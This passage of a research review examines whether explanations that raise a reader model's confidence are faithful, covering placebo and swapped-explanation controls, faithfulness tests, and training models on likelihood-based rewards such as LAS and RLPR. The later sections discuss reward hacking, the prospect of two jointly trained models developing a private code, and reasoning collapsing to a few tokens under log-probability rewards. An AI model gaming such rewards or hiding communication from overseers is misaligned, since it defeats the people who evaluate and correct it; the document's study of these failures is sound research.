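The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A lower criterion means a judge accepts answers more readily, right or wrong. Justifications lowered the average criterion by 0.39 without clearly changing discriminability. A study that tested only explanations for correct answers would have counted the extra acceptances as a benefit and missed the extra mistakes. The confidence gain has the same flaw whenever every explanation supports the true class.

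The effect depends on the reader. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they received explanations, although Luna became more accepting on a second dataset. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5 percent of a set of easy questions correctly by itself, but persuasive explanations still lowered its rejection rate for wrong answers by 7.2 points. Among the 41 persuasion techniques tested, the more rhetorical ones were no more effective than the plainer ones.

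### Sound rationales that change little and errors that change a lot

A reader can also react strongly to an explanation's mistakes while gaining almost nothing from its good points. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, studied systems in which one language model proposes an answer with a rationale and a second model, the verifier, checks it, then returns a final answer and a judgement of whether the answer is supported. For 400 questions from three datasets, they kept the evidence and proposed answer fixed and changed only the rationale.

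Removing the original rationales changed accuracy by at most one point, and rewording them had little effect. The researchers then introduced factual errors, either by replacing a detail such as a name or date or by making the rationale point to a different answer. These errors changed the judgement of support in 34 to 55 percent of cases and the final answer in 2 to 30 percent. The first range is partly due to the instructions, which told the verifier to check the rationale. Without that instruction, the range was 10 to 22 percent.

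A verifier has good grounds to reject a correct answer that comes with a false rationale, so a changed judgement is not always a mistake. But verifiers also accepted false rationales. A person who did not know the verifier's verdicts checked ten of these cases and judged nine of the answers unsupported or unclear.

The verifier already had the evidence and a proposed answer, so a sound rationale had little to add. A confidence gain near zero therefore does not show that a reader ignored the explanation. Changing a fact in the explanation would test that better. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did seem to ignore most rationales, since errors in them changed its judgement of support in only 2 to 8 percent of cases.

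### Why the text works

The simplest cause is a learned association between a word and a label, as with "award-winning". Such associations can be hard to anticipate. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe et al., 2025) traced CLIP's predictions to components inside the model and found hundreds that responded to something unexpected, such as another meaning of a word, part of a compound noun, or writing in the picture. A word with such an association could raise or lower the model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the explanation's argument.

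Vocabulary typical of a class can have the same effect without any single word standing out. CLIP classified flower species with 73.54 percent accuracy when given descriptions of things a photograph cannot show, such as a plant's native region, and 66.92 percent when given descriptions of visible features. Web captions probably mention the region and the species together. The description may be right about where the species grows, but that is no reason to think a particular photograph shows that species.

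Length, layout and tone can also raise confidence. If people write longer explanations for one class than for the others, a reader trained on those explanations can use length as a clue to the class. An untrained reader may respond to confident wording. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested language models that choose between candidates and made one candidate sound more assertive. Under an ordinary prompt, this shifted the outcome probability towards that candidate by 0.04 to 0.11. Under the most resistant prompt, the shift was 0.02 or less, so researchers can reduce the effect by changing the prompt.

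It is less certain whether the mere presence of an explanation raises confidence. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge how far off a forecast of electricity use was. Some received an explanation of that forecast, some received an explanation of a different forecast, and the rest received none.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Average stated confidence (1 to 5) |
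|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| For this forecast | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| For another forecast | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The evidence does not fully support Lukassen and colleagues' conclusion that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. The difference between irrelevant explanations and no explanation was borderline (p = 0.051), and the lack of a significant difference between relevant and irrelevant explanations does not show that their effects were equal. Stated confidence also differs from the probability a model assigns to a class.

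People can likewise find an empty explanation satisfying. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), participants who solved puzzles with an AI agent's help were about as satisfied with placebo explanations as with useful ones, but those who received useful ones scored higher. Comparing scores can therefore distinguish useful explanations from empty ones when satisfaction ratings do not.

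### Placebo text

Subtracting the gain of a placebo text from the explanation's gain removes the effect of length, layout and tone, provided that the placebo matches the explanation in all of them:

gain over placebo = p(true class | input, explanation) − p(true class | input, placebo)

The probability for the input alone appears in both gains, so it cancels out.

The subtraction can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems explain the race-dog pair, to which the reader initially assigns a 0.70 probability of contradiction. The first system writes three numbered steps: "1. The premise mentions a race. 2. The hypothesis mentions a yard. 3. A dog wearing a number is probably far from home." The second writes "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

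The placebo for the first is "1. Read the premise. 2. Read the hypothesis. 3. Compare the two sentences with care." The placebo for the second is "A grand piano is not usually in someone's car", which keeps the sentence pattern and the word "not". Suppose also that most of the numbered explanations in the reader's training data argued for contradiction. All the numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Probability with explanation | Gain | Probability with placebo | Placebo's gain | Gain over placebo |
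|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| One sentence | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The three steps have the higher raw gain, but most of it comes from the layout. When each explanation is compared with its own placebo, the single sentence has the larger gain. This is also true in log-odds, where the gain over placebo is 1.25 for the single sentence and 0.59 for the three steps.

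A single placebo for both explanations would not have worked, because it could match the layout of only one. Any one placebo may also have an accidental effect. Writing many placebos and reporting how often the explanation outscores them is safer, as ICE does with random highlights. Probabilities also saturate near 0 and 1, so the log-odds are worth reporting too.

Placebo text does not control for vocabulary unless the writer matches that too. "Award-winning" would easily beat a neutral word of the same length.

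### Explanations taken from other examples

A swapped explanation is a real explanation of a different example. It is easy to obtain and has a natural style, but what it controls for depends on which class it comes from. An explanation from the same class keeps that class's typical vocabulary and any statement of the label, so "The answer is contradiction" would score no higher than a swapped copy of itself. An explanation that scores higher than same-class swaps must contain something that suits the particular input. Swaps from other classes do not control for vocabulary or label leakage, because they contain the wrong class's words.

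Randomly swapping rationales across all classes is a more limited test. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a model had to match each rationale to one of eight claims. When the researchers paired the rationales with random claims, accuracy fell to roughly chance, 12.5 percent. This shows that the model used the content of the rationales and not a common template, but accuracy would have fallen just as far if each rationale had merely stated its claim.

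Dhaini and colleagues, however, sometimes found only a modest loss when they swapped explanations among the solved examples in a prompt, perhaps because explanations from the same task still contain useful hints.

A swapped explanation can also be worse than no explanation, which makes the real one look better than it is. Cai and colleagues included both kinds of control. Generic text raised the average criterion by 0.08, making the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. Reasoning from another question raised it by 0.95, presumably because it did not fit. The ordinary justifications had lowered the criterion by 0.39, so their effect is 0.47 relative to the generic text and 1.34 relative to the swapped reasoning. Much of the second figure reflects the harm done by the control. Reporting each control's own gain would show this.

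### Explanations for every class

A researcher can also test whether a reader would accept an equally good argument for a wrong answer, which placebos and swaps don't show. The same writer argues for each class, and the researcher measures how much each argument raises the probability of the class it supports. Hase and colleagues' networks already wrote explanations for every possible label, so these arguments need not be hard to produce. If arguments for wrong classes raise probability as much as arguments for the true class, the gain measures the writer's persuasiveness and the reader's tendency to agree.

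The comparison should use log-odds, for the same reason the plausibility ratings needed adjusting. Suppose the correct label is contradiction, and the reader gives it a probability of 0.70 and neutral 0.20. An argument for contradiction raises its probability to 0.90, and an argument for neutral raises neutral's to 0.49. The gains in probability are 0.20 and 0.29, so the argument for the wrong label looks stronger. In log-odds both gains are 1.35, so the reader shows no preference for the correct argument.

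A larger gain for the true class is encouraging, but the reader may have recognised the better argument, or the writer may have argued less well for classes it considered wrong. Asking people to rate the arguments without telling them the true class would help separate these two causes. The arguments should also leave out the class names, to limit label leakage.

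## Experiments on whether useful explanations are faithful

A direct test of whether the confidence gain measures faithfulness would compute the gain for explanations whose faithfulness is known and check whether the faithful ones score higher. Some existing experiments come close by comparing an explanation's usefulness with its result on a faithfulness test, and others by checking whether the faithfulness tests themselves work. Most apply to the confidence gain only by analogy, because they define usefulness differently or never append the explanation to the input.

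### Sufficiency and learning from highlights

Kamp and colleagues wanted to know whether the highlights with the best sufficiency scores are also the ones that classifiers learn most from. They used four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with 110 to 160 million parameters) and six datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and e-SNLI. Counting different versions of the datasets, there were 14 tasks. They trained each model once in the ordinary way and once with an extra penalty:

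loss = classification loss + attention loss

The attention loss is large when the attention weights in the model's last layer differ from the human highlight. Because the test inputs had no highlights, the experiment measures what a model learns from highlights during training. This is only an analogy for what a reader gains from an explanation attached to the input.

The extra training raised the average F1 score on about half of the 14 tasks, ranging from 6 for BERT and GPT-Neo to 8 for ModernBERT. BERT's clearest gain was in recognising arguments on topics missing from its training data, where its F1 score rose by 14 percent, compared with 1 percent on familiar topics.

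If sufficiency identified informative highlights, datasets with lower (better) scores should have benefited more. For BERT, the correlation was −0.49, which is in the expected direction, but with only six datasets it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The other models had weak correlations or none.

The results for individual examples were the opposite of what the researchers expected. They compared the tenth of examples with the highest sufficiency scores, whose highlights were supposedly the least informative, with the tenth with the lowest scores. On the task where highlights had helped BERT most, the version of BERT trained with highlights was right 62 percentage points more often on the high-scoring examples than on the low-scoring ones. The difference was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

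Kamp and colleagues attribute this to the effect of context, but a simpler reason may be that they computed sufficiency for the true class. When a classifier is right, that class has a high probability given the full text, which raises the score whatever the highlight contains. High scores would therefore tend to accompany correct predictions even if the highlights were random. The confidence gain has the reverse problem. It subtracts the probability for the original input, so it tends to be largest where the reader was wrong to begin with. A study that compares gains across examples should therefore control for the starting probability.

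### Choosing explanations for prompts by their faithfulness

Dhaini and colleagues measured usefulness and faithfulness in the same experiment. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B, all much less capable than current models. Each prompt contained six solved examples, with or without explanations. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models, with randomly chosen examples. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

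| Task | No explanations | The model's own | GPT-4o-mini's | People's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Natural language inference (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | 80.1 | |
| Logical expressions | 67.1 | 87.7 | 90.0 | |
| Judging causes in stories | 61.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 | |
| GSM8K | 72.4 | 69.0 | 76.8 | |

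The models' own explanations lowered average accuracy on four of the six tasks, and human explanations made little difference on e-SNLI, although they had helped trained T5 readers on both e-SNLI and ECQA. The T5 readers were given an explanation of the question they were answering, whereas the explanations here were for other questions, so the model could only learn from them how to approach the task. These results therefore again apply to the confidence gain only by analogy.

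Some of the improvement may not come from the explanations in the prompts, because those prompts also told the model to write an explanation with its answer. On logical expressions, asking for step-by-step reasoning without giving any examples raised accuracy from 51.6 to 80.6 percent.

The researchers then chose examples by how faithful the models' own explanations were, using two tests. The three-part test averages three scores. The first measures whether the explanation contains the answers to questions that the model generates from it. The second measures whether the prediction changes when the model rewrites the explanation to support another label. The third measures whether the model identifies the input as inadequate once its key words are removed. In the edit test, the model minimally changes its explanation to support another label, then answers the question again with the edited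 explanation attached. If it switches to the new label, the original explanation counts as faithful.

Like the test in *FaithLM*, the edit test checks whether a model follows text attached to a question, so it comes too close to measuring usefulness. The models had also answered wrongly before writing these explanations for the correct answers. When the researchers instead used explanations of the original wrong answers, which unlike the others could have been faithful to the original predictions, the prompts were less useful for raising accuracy on average.

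The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with choosing examples at random.

| Task | Most faithful, three-part test | Most faithful, edit test | Least faithful, three-part test | Least faithful, edit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | +1.2 | +2.2 | −15.5 | +4.6 |
| e-SNLI | +0.2 | +0.5 | +2.4 | −3.6 |
| Sarcasm | −0.4 | +3.9 | +0.8 | +10.9 |
| Logical expressions | −0.8 | +0.2 | −3.2 | +2.3 |
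| Causes in stories | −1.7 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| GSM8K | +7.3 | −0.3 | −4.8 | −38.3 |
| Average | +1.0 | +0.9 | −3.5 | −4.1 |

Faithful explanations appear slightly more useful on average because of a few extreme results. The 4.1-point loss comes entirely from GSM8K. On the other five tasks, the explanations that the edit test rated least faithful beat random ones by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for those it rated most faithful.

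The three-part test's average gain of 1.0 point depends on one result, Llama 3.3 70B's rise from 55.2 to 90.2 percent on GSM8K. Without that result, the average change is −0.5 points. A score of 55.2 percent is surprisingly low for this model on school mathematics, so something in the random prompts may have disrupted its answers.

Choosing explanations also changes which solved examples appear in the prompt. On e-SNLI, the researchers attached human explanations to the same selected examples. Accuracy was 72.6 percent for the random examples and between 74.1 and 76.3 percent for all four selected sets, including the two chosen for low faithfulness. Changing the examples can therefore affect accuracy by more than the 1-point average gain from choosing faithful explanations.

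The two tests gave opposite results for about half of the explanations. Dhaini and colleagues rightly treat this as a serious problem, but their cutoff could account for some of the disagreement. The three-part test counts only the top quarter of explanations as faithful. If the edit test passed three-quarters of them, the two tests would disagree on at least half, even if they ranked the explanations in the same order. Reporting the correlation between their scores would help show whether the tests rank explanations differently or only differ in strictness.

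### Explanations that help predict a model

The most encouraging evidence for models' explanations of themselves comes from Mayne and colleagues, who measured how much the explanations helped five reader models predict an explained model's answer to a related question:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

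If readers are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent with them, the gain is 10 percentage points. The normalised gain is one-third, because the explanations removed a third of the errors.

The experiment used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Three were medical, one contained moral dilemmas about traffic accidents, and the other three covered income, employees leaving a company and the results of a bank's marketing. The explanations helped for all 18 explained models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or from 11.0 to 36.5 percent when normalised. The average normalised gain was lowest for the moral dilemmas dataset (6.0 percent) and highest for the diabetes dataset (42.8 percent).

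Readers could not have reached a normalised gain of 100 percent, because an explained model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, one of the explained models, a reader who always predicted the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8 percent, compared with the 35.6 percent readers achieved with its explanations. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction.

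As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table gives the normalised gains in percent.

| Family of the explained model | Its own explanations | Another model's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
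| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

Explanations from other models provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Those models had no access to how the explained model reached its answer, so most of the gain cannot depend on such access. Some of their explanations may still be accurate, because different models may use similar criteria. A model's own explanations had a small but consistent advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which is the study's best evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. The advantage appears even for Gemma 3, which does not produce a separate chain of reasoning that it could consult.

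The simulatability gain resembles the confidence gain in form, but the reader predicts the model's answer instead of the true class. In one example, an explanation that cites a patient's age would help a reader predict the model's diagnosis even if that diagnosis were wrong. The moral dilemmas have no true class, so nobody could compute a confidence gain for them.

An experiment could also have the same readers predict the recorded outcome on the other six datasets, with and without the explanation. It would show directly whether the explanations that reveal most about a model also best help a reader find the true class.

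The two studies rank the sources of explanations differently. In Dhaini and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's explanations raised accuracy more than a model's own on four of six tasks and tied on a fifth. In Mayne and colleagues' study, a model's own explanations were better in every model family. Both results make sense if an outside model's explanations can contain more information about the task, while a model's own explanations contain more information about how it behaves. But the studies used different models, prompts and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

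Mayne and colleagues also found, in an initial experiment, that models' explanations were more helpful for predicting the models' behavior when the models stated higher confidence in their answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chains of thought. The more uncertain a model was about its final answer, the less faithful the answer step was by the paper's measure, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. The association weakened or reversed for steps further from the answer, and there was no clear association for the chain as a whole.

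These results concern a model's level of confidence and may not hold for a rise in confidence. An explanation can raise a low probability more than a high one, so if uncertain answers tend to come with less faithful explanations, the largest confidence gains could occur where explanations are least faithful.

### Explanations of known faithfulness

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats agreement between faithfulness tests as separate from evidence that any of them is valid. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* offers a way to check whether such tests are valid by changing what a model believes.

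For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", for example, the researchers make two altered versions of a language model, one in which Rihanna is a researcher and another in which she is a lawyer. Both versions answer "No", but for different reasons. An explanation that she is a researcher, not a singer, is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. The researchers then apply a faithfulness test to one version with a pair of explanations, one saying she is a researcher and the other saying she is a lawyer. The test's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher, so a test that scored explanations at random, without ties, would get 0.5.

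The main experiment used Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies about cities and countries, counting objects in a category, and answering questions that take several steps. The researchers altered the models by supplying the new facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations to match. The table summarises the eight results for each test, one for each combination of task and model.

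| Test | What the researcher does | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, reasoning first | Compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.561 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning, which should not change the prediction | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.554 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation afterwards | Makes the same comparison for an explanation that follows the answer | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.549 |
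| Adding mistakes | Puts errors into the reasoning | 0.405 | 0.599 | 0.508 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.266 | 0.824 | 0.487 |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.286 | 0.752 | 0.460 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps an observer predict the answer | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.019 |
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts words and checks whether the explanation mentions them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

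Paraphrasing was the only test to score above 0.5 in all eight results, and five of those results were statistically significant. Even so, in more than four pairs out of ten it did not favour the faithful explanation. No test did significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions.

CC-SHAP, a measure from Parcalabescu and Frank, got its highest scores with Gemma on the analogies. These scores deserve less trust than the others because the alterations may not have worked there. The researchers checked the alterations by measuring whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to each model than the unfaithful one. It was for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies. If a model still relied on the original facts, the researchers' labels of faithful and unfaithful would be wrong.

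Most of the near-zero scores for simulatability probably reflect ties. Like LAS, this simulatability test counts right and wrong predictions instead of comparing probabilities. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so they usually get the same score, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. A score of 0.013 therefore means the test rarely scored the faithful explanation higher, not that it usually scored the unfaithful one higher. If a tie counted as half, a test that always produced ties would get 0.5.

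Recording changes in probability avoids most ties. With Qwen on fact-checking, the filler-token test scored 0.008 when it gave only a yes-or-no verdict and 0.824 when it used probabilities. The four tests of reasoning that the researchers tried both ways all did better with probabilities on every task.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the confidence gain directly. Replacing the right-or-wrong predictions in the simulatability score with probabilities would turn it into the gain for the predicted class. The two explanations would then rarely tie, but the faithful one might not score higher. Both deny that Rihanna is a singer, so both reveal the answer "No", and a separate reader has no reason to prefer either. If the altered model is its own reader, the explanation that matches its altered facts might raise its confidence more. The original confidence gain would penalise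 both explanations, because the true answer is "Yes".

The overall results changed little when the researchers altered the models' weights instead of their prompts, although most scores were lower and the ranking of the tests changed. Scores were also generally lower for explanations that the models wrote themselves. Versions of Qwen with 32 and 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement over the one with 7 billion.

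### Why accurate tests can disagree

Two faithfulness tests can conflict even when neither contains an error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this using an invented model with four input features. The model gives its predicted class a probability of 1 when all four are present. Each explanation gives every feature an importance score, and the two highest-scoring features form the highlight. The table rescales the paper's numbers to probabilities.

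| Importance scores for features 1 to 4 | Highlight | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's importance score and the drop in probability when only that feature is removed. The scores in the first row match all four drops exactly, but that explanation has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Each of the three explanations is the best on one measure. The rankings can differ this much because the features interact. Removing feature 1 lowers the probability by 0.60, yet features 1 and 2 alone give a probability of only 0.05.

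The paper considers three possible reasons for such conflicts: researchers mean different things by faithfulness, they measure the same quantity with different errors, or they agree that an explanation must be accurate but don't specify what it claims. The paper argues for the third. The example supports this, since all its numbers are exact, which rules out measurement error. Averaging the three measures would not resolve the conflict, because a highlight can be right about one claim and wrong about another.

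An explanation's purpose can help determine which claim to test. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their example used a profile well above the approval threshold, but the paper argues for one close to it, because the notice should show where the application fell short. Changing the profile can change which reasons rank highest, even if the model stays the same.

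The paper deals only with highlights and importance scores, but its argument also applies to appended text. As in the X-ray example, a sentence can raise a classifier's confidence without giving the reason for its original prediction.

### Correct information behind a wrong explanation

A model that contains good information may also still write a bad explanation. *Decodable but Not Faithful* trained language models to label properties of computer programs, such as how their running time grows, and to write explanations in prose. It also trained a small classifier to recover the correct labels from the model's internal numbers at the words of the explanation, and rewarded the language model for making the labels recoverable. With twelve properties, the average recovery score was 98.6 percent with the reward and 28.6 percent without it.

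The prose was still wrong. For example, one program sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item, so its running time grows with the square of the list's length. The model labelled the running time correctly, but wrote that the program adds up a list in a single pass. In a controlled repeat with GPT-2, the classifier recovered the labels perfectly, but the prose stated the right running time in about 18 percent of cases, below the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three options.

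This failure arose partly because the researchers had trained the model on programs paired with mismatched explanations, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training leads to such errors. In this experiment, the reward could not correct them. Making the reward up to 10,000 times stronger did not improve the prose, because the reward acted on the model's internal numbers and not on the words the model wrote.

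The analogy has limits because the confidence gain depends on the words. A reader given the sorting program with the sentence about adding up a list would probably become less confident in the correct running time. The gain would then be negative, as it should be for that explanation.

Another experiment in the same paper raises a more serious concern about the confidence gain. A model received short mathematical proofs with written rationales, and a classifier used the model's internal numbers at the words of the rationale to predict whether Lean, a proof-checking program, would accept the proof. The classifier was right on every ordinary example. The researchers then paired valid proofs with rationales for rejecting them, and invalid proofs with rationales for accepting them. The classifier's predictions matched the rationale every time and the proof in only 1 percent of cases.

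The reader's perfect score had depended on rationales that always matched the proofs. The researchers had drawn the rationales for valid and invalid proofs from different sets of sentences, so the reader could identify the label from the wording alone. A reader with a high confidence gain on ordinary examples might also be relying on the wording.

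## What happens when models are trained to raise the score

Training a model to raise the score is a harder test of the score than using it to grade existing explanations. Any shortcuts in existing explanations are there by accident, but training makes whatever scores well more common. If one explanation in a thousand pushes the reader model toward the true class without giving a reason, it hardly affects the average score, but training can turn it into the model's usual style. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes as a rise in the reward while the true objective falls. Detecting it requires a separate measure of the objective. Accuracy works if the objective is a correct answer, but a researcher who wants faithful explanations also needs a test of faithfulness.

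### A training game from 2020

Hase and colleagues, who designed LAS to limit the influence of label leakage, also tried to train models for it. One T5 model, the task model, predicted a label and wrote an explanation. A second, the observer, tried to predict the task model's label, and the two trained together. The reward for an explanation was

reward = α × p(predicted class | input, explanation) − (1 − α) × p(predicted class | explanation)

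where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose α is 0.5. "The answer is contradiction" might give the observer a probability of 0.99 with or without the race-dog pair, for a reward of zero. If the sentence about race tracks and yards gives 0.90 with the pair and 0.60 alone, its reward is 0.15.

The penalty leaves a loophole for text that gives away the answer only in combination with the input. Suppose an observer sees the three options of a multiple-choice question only as part of the input. The explanation "The second option" then identifies the answer only when the observer also has the question, so the reward could be about 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.33.

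The researchers used two training methods. One approximated the choice of words with a smooth function, so that they could use the observer's error to adjust the task model directly. The other, REINFORCE, made explanations more or less likely according to their reward. The table gives LAS in percentage points.

| Dataset and type of explanation | Before the game | Smooth approximation | REINFORCE |
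|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, written without a label | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
| SNLI, written for the predicted label | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| CommonsenseQA, written without a label | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| CommonsenseQA, written for the predicted label | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

With the smooth approximation, only the first of the four changes was statistically significant. REINFORCE was unstable, so its results are less reliable. The penalty seemed to reduce leakage. In the last row's setting, with the smooth approximation, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58 to 75.21 percent, and the observer's accuracy fell from 92.31 to 87.68 percent.

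Similarity to human explanations, measured by BLEU, fell in every setting. Hase and colleagues warn that two models trained together may come to use words in ways that people do not. BLEU is too crude to show whether this happened, but a private code between the models would earn as much reward as a good explanation.

### RLPR, step by step

Developers now commonly train language models to reason by having them write a chain of thought and an answer, then rewarding correct answers. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, but it often rejects correct free-form answers because of their wording. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the program with the model's own probability for a reference answer:

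1. The model receives a question and writes eight responses, each with reasoning and an answer.
2. The researchers replace the answer in each response with the reference answer.
3. They run the model on the edited response, record its probability for each token of the reference answer, and average these probabilities to get a score, r.
4. They compute the same score without the reasoning, r′.
5. The reward is r − r′, with negative values set to zero.
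6. Training makes responses more likely if their reward is above the average for the question.

The subtraction in step 5 makes the reward a confidence gain. The model being explained also reads the explanation, which comes before the answer.

Averaging the probabilities keeps one unusual word from dominating the score. Yu, Ji and colleagues compare an answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one where the first probability is 0.05. Multiplying the probabilities makes the second score five times the first, while averaging them gives nearly equal scores of 0.54 and 0.55. On TheoremQA, a set of science problems, the researchers got 55.4 percent accuracy with averaging and 33.5 percent with the likelihood of the whole answer.

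The next table gives the average percent accuracy on seven sets of questions. The rule-based program and RLPR used the same training questions, none of which were mathematical.

| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based program | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

These improvements are useful, but much of RLPR's advantage over the program may come from grading answers more accurately. When people labelled responses to 50 general questions as right or wrong, the program's grades separated the two groups with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The probability reward did considerably better. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. A reference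 answer provides independent evidence of whether the model's answer is correct, but not of whether the reasoning describes how the model reached it.

### What the subtraction contributes

Without step 4 and the cut-off at zero, accuracy fell from 55.4 to 52.7 percent on TheoremQA and from 56.5 to 54.1 percent on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. Yu, Ji and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to removing the influence of the question and the reference answer. However, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues prove in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) that subtracting a quantity that does not depend on the reasoning leaves the average training update unchanged. The score r′ is such a quantity because it is the same for all eight responses to a question.

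The cut-off at zero does change the update. Suppose r′ is 0.6 and four responses score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their differences from the group's average are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3, whether or not r′ is subtracted. With the cut-off, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the differences become −0.1, −0.1, 0 and +0.2, so training no longer distinguishes between the two worst responses. If no response beats r′, all the rewards are zero and the question doesn't affect the update. RLPR also drops questions whose rewards barely vary, so the cut-off affects which questions remain.

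The improvement therefore probably comes from the cut-off and its effect on this filter. It is also small. TheoremQA had 747 questions in this experiment, so each accuracy has a standard error of almost 2 points, though testing both versions on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

Subtracting the starting confidence therefore matters when a researcher reports the score, but without a cut-off it does not change what this kind of training favours. It cannot discourage text that merely pushes the model toward the answer. The second term in Hase and colleagues' reward can discourage such text, because that term depends on the explanation. RLPR also compares reasoning against no text, so it does not separate the effect of the content from that of length or layout, as a placebo control would.

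### Probability and log-probability as rewards

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several rewards on models with 3 billion parameters. The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 on MATH, a set of problems with short answers. "Most likely answer" is accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token, and "sampled answer" is accuracy when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Perplexity falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the reference answer, so lower is better.

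| Training | Most likely answer (%) | Sampled answer (%) | Perplexity | Reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 | 222 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 | 452 |
| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 | 429 |
| Average token probability, as in RLPR | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 | 420 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 | 381 |

All four rewards produced similar accuracy when the model gave its most likely answer. The probability reward has the same average as a reward for correct answers, because the probability of the reference answer is the chance that a sampled answer will match it. Computing that chance directly only removes the randomness from sampling an answer.

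Because log-probability heavily penalises near-zero probabilities, the model trained on it learned to assign some probability to every plausible answer. This improved its perplexity but made it sample wrong answers more often.

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, also found little difference on mathematics and science. Average accuracy was 31.49 percent with a log-probability reward and 31.48 percent with a reward for correct answers. On general questions, the log-probability reward did better, at 36.37 percent compared with 34.56 percent.

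### Reasoning that shrinks to nothing

The rewards had very different effects when the reference answers were long. On a set of mathematical proofs, Qwen learned almost nothing from the probability reward, because the chance of reproducing an entire proof word for word is close to zero. With the log-probability reward, perplexity improved from 3.27 to 2.77, but the reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to 5, including formatting. A model that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained to write the proofs without any reasoning had the same perplexity. Rewarding average token probability had nearly the same effect, leaving 10 tokens of reasoning.

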